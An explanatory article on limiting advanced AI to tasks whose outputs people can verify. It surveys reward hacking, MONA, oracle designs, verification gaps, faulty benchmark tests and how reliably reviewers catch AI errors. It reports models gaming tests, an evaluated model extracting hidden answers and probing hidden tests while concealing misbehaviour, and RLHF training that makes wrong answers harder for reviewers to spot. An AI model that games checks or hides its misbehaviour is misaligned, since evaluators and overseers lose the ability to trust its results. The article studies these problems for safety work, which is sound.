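# Restricting advanced AI to tasks whose outputs humans can verify

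## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Restricting advanced AI to tasks whose outputs humans can verify is a proposal in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. People would use a powerful system only where they can tell whether it has done the job properly, or would accept its answers only with a justification they can test. An output is verifiable if a person can establish whether it is correct, alone or with trusted tools, with acceptable effort and expense and before harm is done. A completed sudoku is verifiable, but a forty-year plan for a national pension fund mostly isn't, because the money will be gone before anyone knows whether the plan worked.

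This proposal relies on people checking a system's outputs, whereas much other safety work tries to change what the system learns to aim for. Whatever the system has learned, a bad answer does little damage if somebody spots it in time and throws it away.

### How a proxy parts from its purpose

Nobody can write down everything people want from a legal opinion or a piece of software, so developers train AI on a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. For chatbots, the proxy often comes from people choosing the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model.

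Developers know that the proxy score agrees with human judgement only on the answers people judged, and those came from an earlier system. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a good proxy relative to some baseline way of behaving. The proxy's scores must correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the baseline produces. In ordinary human driving, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible proxy. But the correlation covers only ordinary driving, and average speed also goes up if slow cars never get onto the road. The paper calls it reward hacking when a system optimises such a proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the baseline had.

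Training deliberately moves the system away from that baseline. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the more strongly developers optimise, the more the system may produce responses unlike the ones people labelled. In the book's example, if longer answers tended to win the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot can then easily get a high score by writing longer answers. A more capable system can search a wider range of outputs, so it has more chances to find ones whose scores don't match their quality. This mismatch is called Goodhart divergence, after the economist Charles Goodhart. His principle is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to AI training.

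Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2023. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, so that they could compare the proxy with the truth. As they optimised against the proxy, the true reward first rose and then, past a certain point, stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how that point depends on the amount of human judgement behind the proxy. Their bound on the achievable gain in true reward is

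gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, K is how far training may move the system from its starting point (measured by KL divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ), M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. The reasoning is similar to that for picking the best of N candidates. If quality follows a bell curve, the best one sits roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average, and more optimisation amounts to a larger N. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average, and extra optimisation past that point doesn't help.

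Because of the logarithm, extra human comparisons soon add little. Under the rough form of the law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The model is stylised, since it treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. A ceiling on gains is also less serious than a collapse. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one, the law fitted the results closely.

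A small recent case looks more like collapse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model against a proxy and tested it on 320 unseen examples. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legalese, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The researchers could see the fall in accuracy because they had the right answers, but a client without them would have seen longer and more assured advice.

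Greater capability can make this worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found in its experiments that larger models earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and that the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly. Sudden drops make it harder to learn a proxy's limits by studying weaker systems first.

Not every flawed proxy behaves like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so choosing the top-scoring output does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation finds. Developers also collect fresh human judgements on the new outputs and retrain the reward model. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the divergence, with smaller gains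 each round. It also assumes that people can judge the new outputs.

The proposal limits advanced AI to tasks whose outputs people can check. If an output scores well on the proxy used to judge the system's work but is actually bad, someone can find the fault, discard the output and correct the proxy. The proxy will still sometimes diverge from what people want, but the limit is meant to ensure that they notice before the output is used.

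Some theoretical work supports limiting an AI's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably tends towards catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour stays safe. Constraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. However, the theorem is about constraint in general and gives no particular reason to restrict AI to tasks whose outputs people can check.

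### Three versions of the limit

People who favour the idea can mean rather different things by it.

One version of the proposal restricts the *domain*, allowing AI only for kinds of work where a reliable check exists. A traveller could ask an AI for a train connection and confirm it in the timetable, but could not ask it whether to emigrate. Much of the early market for generative AI fell within this limit because, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) observes, people can judge a chatbot's reply or a picture with little effort. What else the domain version permits depends on how good the check has to be. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, ranks fields on eight tiers by the quality of their checks. Theorem proving is at the top because a proof assistant (a program that tests a formal proof line by line) can certify the result. Software that people can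 run against tests comes next, expert judgement is near the bottom, and a model's own opinion of its work is last. The survey concludes that almost no research field besides theorem proving comes with a free and sound check. A strict reading would therefore limit AI to mathematics and not much else, while a looser one would also allow most programming.

Another version lets the AI work on any task, but people accept an output only if it comes with a proof, argument or record that a person or a simple program can use to check whether the output is right. Someone who has an AI prepare a tax return might insist on a receipt and a rule for every deduction, without needing to know how the AI found the deductions. The strictest form is a gatekeeper, a system that lets an output take effect only if a proof shows that the output meets a precise specification.

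The remaining version restricts the AI's *actions*. The AI may take a step only if people can see beforehand that the step is a good one. For example, a homeowner who lets an AI run a renovation might allow it to order work only if the reason makes sense to her before any wall comes down, even if its last renovation turned out well.

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this last version into a training method called MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, gives an early step credit for all the reward that follows, so a system can learn to set up a trick in step one and be rewarded for it in step two. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness. That estimate must not depend on the actual outcome.

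The researchers tested MONA on a programming exercise in which a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. The tests were rewarded for being valid and correct, regardless of how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then pass them with poor code. With MONA and the same supervision, the model got a lower measured score but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment was small, with only two steps, and the researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected answers.

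Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies that humans don't yet understand. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, and after the game they understood that it was brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. The domain version of the proposal would allow AlphaGo, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won. The effect of the restriction therefore depends heavily on whether people must be able to check the result or the reasoning that leads to it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because they consider the possible harm still limited.

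### The particle accelerator

People can judge how well an AI plays Go by the final score. In a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a harder case, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

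Approval is sometimes reasonable. If an accelerator fails to work, it wastes a lot of money, but everyone finds out. A design is more worrying if it works as promised but also does something nobody asked for, or if its fault shows only after it has done its damage. Refusal gives up more as the AI gets better, because people can follow a smaller share of its good ideas. It also shuts out some of what Christiano calls inaccessible information, which a model knows but people can neither check directly nor reliably train it to report. He thought the dilemma could arrive well before AI matched people in every field, since a system may be far beyond human understanding in one field while it lags in others.

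Under the domain version, no one would have asked the AI the question. Under the action version, people would refuse the design unless physicists could see its merit. Only the justification version offers an alternative to approving blindly or refusing outright. People would send the AI back for an argument they can follow, which works only if such an argument exists and is honest.

### From the proof-only oracle to Aguirre's tools

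An older thought experiment takes this restriction nearly as far as it can go. A superhuman AI is sealed off from the world and may output only formal proofs of theorems people give it. A small, simple program, whose code the AI does not know, checks each proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then deletes it. If the proof is valid, people learn only that the theorem is provable. Because they never read the AI's output, it has no chance to mislead them, provided the checking program is sound.

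This oracle looks safe, but it is hard to say what good it would do. Nobody had a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe that needed only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable in order to work. Proposing that humanity build *only* such oracles does not solve this, because humanity lacks the ability to coordinate on that, and the oracle gives other developers no reason to stop building different systems.

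The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would restrict much less. He argues that governments should prevent any single system from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people, and should encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he asks for two kinds of human control. People should make the important decisions themselves, and where a system acts alone, its makers should supply a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and that this is a real drawback, but he argues that people can still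 get the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be irreversible.

Aguirre's limit partly overlaps with the verification proposal, but it restricts systems by their properties rather than outputs by whether people can check them. He would allow a smart, general and passive oracle, which could produce the accelerator design that no one understands. Conversely, a recipe for a chemical weapon may be fully checkable, and it is dangerous because it is correct. Aguirre treats such misuse as a separate risk that calls for restrictions on who gets access to powerful tools.

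### Two kinds of competitiveness

The oracle was safe but useless. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) argues that any safety proposal must be competitive as well as safe. Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that doing nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but leaves the world just as exposed to whatever other people build. He divides competitiveness into two parts.

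*Training competitiveness* means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system in the proposed way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* means that the finished system can do what people want advanced AI for, and so can fill the economic roles that a rival system would fill. A method can have one without the other. Hubinger's example is a scheme in which a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. The scheme might be training competitive but not performance competitive if the hardest problems need flashes of insight that no chain of human-sized steps can reproduce.

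Each version of the limit risks failing these tests in a different way. Keeping AI to checkable domains adds little or nothing to the cost of training, and its disadvantage is almost entirely in performance, because it rules out whole lines of work. Requiring a justification can make training more expensive and performance worse, since developers must train the system to produce justifications and may have to discard good answers that lack them. Advance approval requires a supply of competent human judgement during training, or a trustworthy substitute for it, and also rules out any good action that the overseer would not recognise as good beforehand, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

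## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Restricting AI to tasks whose outputs humans can verify is worthwhile only if checking the work takes people less effort than doing it themselves. The generation-verification gap is researchers' term for the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking a sudoku against the rules fully settles whether it is right, but seeing photographs load on a website doesn't show how safely it stores passwords.

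### Factoring, and why it is a special case

Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks a friend to recover them from the product. As Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the friend has practically no hope of finding them but can check a proposed answer in a split second. Checking only means multiplying the proposed numbers and comparing the result with the product, which takes about a million single-digit multiplications by the method taught in school. Finding the primes by trying divisors one by one could take something like 10^1000 attempts. Much faster methods exist, but they are still hopeless on ordinary computers for numbers of that size.

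NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. This means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" is in NP, and the factor is the certificate. P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, a program can check the answers to some questions quickly but cannot always find them quickly.

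Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into the conjecture that P ≠ NP, because NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops running, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. Commenters objected that this comparison is unfair, since the programmer can pick one easy program while the checker has to handle all of them. A buyer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so.

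One commenter suggested the neater example of multiplying two primes. The multiplication is easy, but someone who receives only the product must factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the primes, the check is easy too. Accepting an AI's answer only with a justification is attractive because the AI can likewise supply whatever makes the check easy.

A more serious limit of the analogy is that most human tasks have no exact test. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines shopping for a fridge. To turn this into an NP problem, he would have to write a formula that is true only for the fridge that best serves his long-term values, and he has no idea how. A mathematical proof that one fridge is best wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. A commenter observed that choosing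 a fridge becomes a computation only once somebody writes down how to score a fridge. Legal opinions and school curricula have the same problem.

### Five ways to check one program

People therefore rely on several kinds of check, most of them weaker than the one for factoring. An AI might, for example, write the program that calculates an insulin pump's doses from a diabetic patient's blood glucose readings.

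A *formal proof* could establish that the program never orders more than a set dose in any hour. It would cover every possible input, including sensor readings nobody thought of, and a computer can usually check a finished proof quickly. Stating precisely what to prove takes longer. Wentworth estimates that expressing what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and he would expect a security expert to distrust the assumptions behind the proof. A proof about the maximum dose also doesn't show whether that maximum is safe for a small child.

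In an *automated test*, engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with what they expected. They could replay thousands of recorded glucose readings in minutes, and repeat this after every change to the code. But they learn only about the cases they included. If no test covers the night when the clocks change, the program could pass them all and still deliver a dose twice that night.

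A *physical experiment* includes the parts of the world that a proof or a test leaves out, such as the pump's motor and the patient's body. Engineers could fill the pump with salt water and measure what comes out over a week, and doctors could then run a trial lasting several months. The experiment can't run much faster than the process it studies, and it misses harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a fault injures one patient in 10,000, there is about a 97 per cent chance that it will injure no one in a trial of 300.

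*Expert judgement* can address questions that nobody has turned into a test. A diabetes specialist could read the dosing rule in an afternoon and object that it makes no sense for someone who has just been for a run. The next section discusses how much the specialist would miss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that experts rarely judge an output on its own. When a colleague writes code, a reviewer usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to write it well. It is harder to get such evidence about an AI, so the reviewer has to rely more on the code itself.

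The remaining option is *waiting for the outcome*. A hospital could give patients the pump and count emergencies over the following years. This comes closest to measuring the goal of healthier patients, but patients suffer the consequences of any mistake. Under the definition of verifiable output used here, a check must come before the harm, so waiting counts only where failures are minor and reversible, as with a new layout for the pump's menu.

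Waiting to see the outcome doesn't always reveal who or what was at fault. Wentworth describes a company whose 100 workers must all do their parts correctly for an expensive, one-off product to work. When the launch fails, the worker who built one backup connector can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project of its own.

### When automated tests fail

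Programming looks like one of the easiest fields in which to restrict AI to verifiable tasks, because people can run the code. Two cases from 2026 show how much that depends on the tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug or request in an open-source project. The model is given the description and the existing code, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems audited had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

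In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, so the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

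The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and faulty tests were most likely to turn up there. Still, it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500. An earlier review, in which three software experts independently examined every problem, had missed these faults. To find them, OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem and another team to confirm each fault.

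The tests also passed some work that showed less skill than it seemed to. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for. The model's code was correct, but its written reasoning showed that it passed partly because it remembered the parameter from the project's published release notes.

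Tests that reject correct code waste good work. For a safety limit, it is worse if the tests accept work that isn't what people asked for, and this is more likely when a model looks for weaknesses in its tests. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

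METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. When METR counted the cheating as success, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

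The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied on expert judgement instead of the automated test, and concluded from other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals.

### Can a buyer judge work they could not do?

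Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, has no test suite. Some researchers still hope to hand much of it to AI, an idea debated at length on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request is nonsense.

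Wentworth expects that people who outsource alignment research to AI won't know which questions to ask and may be happy with work that merely looks right. People usually improve a product by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but this fails if the client can't tell that anything has gone wrong. He thinks having a second AI criticise the first does little to help, because the main obstacle is the client's own lack of understanding.

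Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves far too much, because people outsource mental work all the time. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, could not have designed an iPhone by himself. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, listed products that were hard to engineer but easy to see working: the iPhone made calls and played music, the Apollo 11 astronauts landed on the moon and came home, and an ordinary trial showed that the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 worked. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a moon landing without knowing how to build a rocket, so long as capable engineers existed and believed he would pay. By contrast, Louis XV of France had the money to reward whoever made a smallpox vaccine, but his era had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

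Wentworth instead thinks outsourcing mostly succeeds because the product is fairly standard and other experts can spot bad work even when customers can't. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. He also mentions his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid someone to write a customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess. Simon Fischer pointed out that people don't need to know programming to notice that an app is slow and full of bugs, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't recognise a good developer beforehand, and he couldn't afford to keep paying developers to build the whole app until one did it well.

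DirectedEvolution's examples fit tasks where buyers can observe the qualities they want, and where a failure does little enough harm that they can reject it and try again. Wentworth's argument fits tasks where buyers don't know to look for the qualities that matter. He believes that most things in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he never noticed when he bought them. Both arguments can apply to the same object. Someone who buys a phone can hear that it makes calls, but can't see whether a software flaw lets a stranger read her messages.

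Only some alignment research is easier to check than to do. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds: work that aims to raise a measurable score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. The first is the easiest to check. He is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment research too, because people have a good record of judging normal science, and he hopes that automating it will produce better ways to check conceptual work. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* considers training an AI on research that is easy to grade and relying on it to do equally well on research that isn't. To test this, developers could withhold alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the AI rediscovers. Success would show that the AI can do such research, but it would be weaker evidence of how the AI behaves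 when nobody knows the answer.

Wentworth's critics also noticed that his argument counts against research done by humans. Steven Byrnes wrote that if people can't recognise a good solution, then solving the problem without AI is hopeless as well. Wentworth answered that people can come to understand alignment better, and that as they do, they can check more of it and so outsource more of it. Holden Karnofsky, who was more hopeful about outsourcing, also wanted people to do alignment research themselves now, partly so that they could automate it well later. By this point, they mostly disagreed about how well people need to understand alignment to outsource it.

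### Checking for what should not be there

Someone who pays a contractor for code needs to know whether it does the job and whether it contains anything harmful. The second question is harder because a single example can prove that a flaw exists, but proving that there are none requires ruling out every place where one might be. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* compared this to co-NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where a "no" has a proof that a program can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a plan is free of hidden messages, anyone who finds a message can show it to others, but a clean plan comes with no equally simple proof that it is clean.

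This favours an attacker, who has to hide only one flaw, while the defender must search everywhere. But AI can help the defender. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that if one model points out a possible bug in another's code, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. If the explanation is too hard to follow, the model can demonstrate a security flaw by breaking into a test copy of the program. Once people have fixed every reported flaw and the model reports no more, they still have to decide whether to believe that none are left.

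Sometimes people can avoid this problem by restricting the form of the output. Most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. They accept a simpler format instead, which makes harmful content much easier to keep out.

Even an output with nothing hidden in it can have bad consequences. A chess referee can see that a move is legal, but whether the move is good depends on every possible reply. The commenter who drew the comparison with co-NP also suggested that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world could be a problem of this kind. It would then resemble the problems in PSPACE, which include many questions about whether a player can force a win. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is larger than NP. A proof or a test can show that the insulin pump's program follows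 its dosing rule, but people have to run a trial or wait to find out what the rule does to patients.

METR faced the problem of proving that a model has no dangerous tendencies when it considered what GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating meant for safety. The model cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it could be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, tests before release can't settle whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

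## How reliably do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 discharge letters for a hospital, 100 of them contain a mistake, and doctors review each one before it goes out. (These numbers are invented.) If the doctors catch 80 per cent of the bad letters and needlessly reject 5 per cent of the good ones, they send out 20 bad letters and 855 good ones, so 2.3 per cent of the letters patients receive are wrong. If they catch only 40 per cent of the bad letters, they send out 60 of them, and the share rises to 6.6 per cent.

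In general, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and f the share of good outputs that they reject. Then

wrong share among accepted outputs = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Review lowers the share of wrong outputs only if d is greater than f. A doctor who decided by tossing a coin would catch half the bad letters but also reject half the good ones, and 10 per cent of the letters sent would still be wrong. A better AI can make up for weaker reviewing. If only 2 per cent of the drafts were wrong and doctors caught 40 per cent of those, 1.3 per cent of the letters sent would be wrong, a smaller share than in the first example. However, the formula gives every mistake the same weight, whether it is a misspelt street or a tenfold overdose.

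It is also tempting to treat d as a fact about the reviewer, when it depends on the AI too.

### Training can make mistakes harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reliably people catch a model's mistakes before and after it is trained to win human approval. They used two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Both were rewarded with scores meant to imitate human judgement. Reviewers checked outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

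After training, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers caught about 70 per cent of the wrong programs before training and 52 per cent afterwards. For wrong answers about passages, the share caught fell from 53 to 30 per cent with a reward based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, and from 59 to 35 per cent with a reward built for the task. After training with this second reward, reviewers gave the wrong verdict on 58.5 per cent of all the answers, more than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between the two options.

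The reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazy. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward that measured correctness directly. These models got better at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the imperfect reward caused the damage, as one would expect from Goodhart divergence.

These models are small and now old, so the figures can't show how often current systems mislead people. The reviewers also had only three minutes, which is too short to read a whole passage of the length used, and they might have done much better with an afternoon.

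In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and said the mental load was overwhelming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. When participants reviewed the usual long record of those steps, they missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that judges a new review tool by its reviewers' confidence could therefore wrongly conclude that d had risen.

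### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should doubt it. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can plant a mistake in the advice and see how doctors respond.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

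Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's advice was faulty in three of those cases. If the two groups did equally well in the other three, the gap in the cases with faulty advice must have been about 28 points.

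The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good help. A doctor who ignored a bad suggestion and made an ordinary diagnosis would still do worse than a colleague who had received the right answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included their performance without AI. Correct advice helped them greatly, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

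Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases either with a language model or with conventional resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have rejected correct suggestions, which would mean a high f, or they may not have asked the model for the right things.

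Both trials used written cases, as most randomised studies of this kind do, and doctors may behave differently with a patient in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who hadn't. This is some reassurance that doctors weren't simply copying the AI. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the trial couldn't measure how many the doctors would have caught.

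### Does the skill of checking fade?

A reviewer who works with an AI every day might also get worse at spotting things without it. Colonoscopy is a useful test case because many doctors now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen as they search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Although these doctors aren't reviewing a finished answer, they need the same skill to notice a growth the software has missed.

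According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures. In the three months after it became routine, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

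The researchers compared two periods and did not assign anyone to use the software. Patients may have differed between the periods, or something else at the centres may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

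A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures at the start, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their starting rate.

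The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors through all three phases, which makes its comparison stronger than one between two periods of routine work. But it doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill, because the data for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The two studies also measured slightly different things, and the Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but these studies don't establish that it happens.

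### Being persuaded and being fooled

Some reviewers will question the AI about its work, and a persuasive AI might convince them that the work is correct when it isn't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how persuasive current systems are. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did.

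In another experiment, participants had a chat and could then donate any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who discussed the charity with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who discussed it with the AI gave about 21 pence more.

None of this directly measures d. The participants were volunteers from an online survey panel, and nobody asked them to look for errors or paid them for finding any. Changing one's mind about a policy also isn't a mistake in the way that approving a faulty insulin pump is. A reviewer with a checklist and the patient's records is better able to catch errors than someone chatting about politics.

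Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and compared the results with participants' sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Reviewers who judge an AI's honesty by how a conversation feels are therefore likely to do badly, and would do better to look up its claims.

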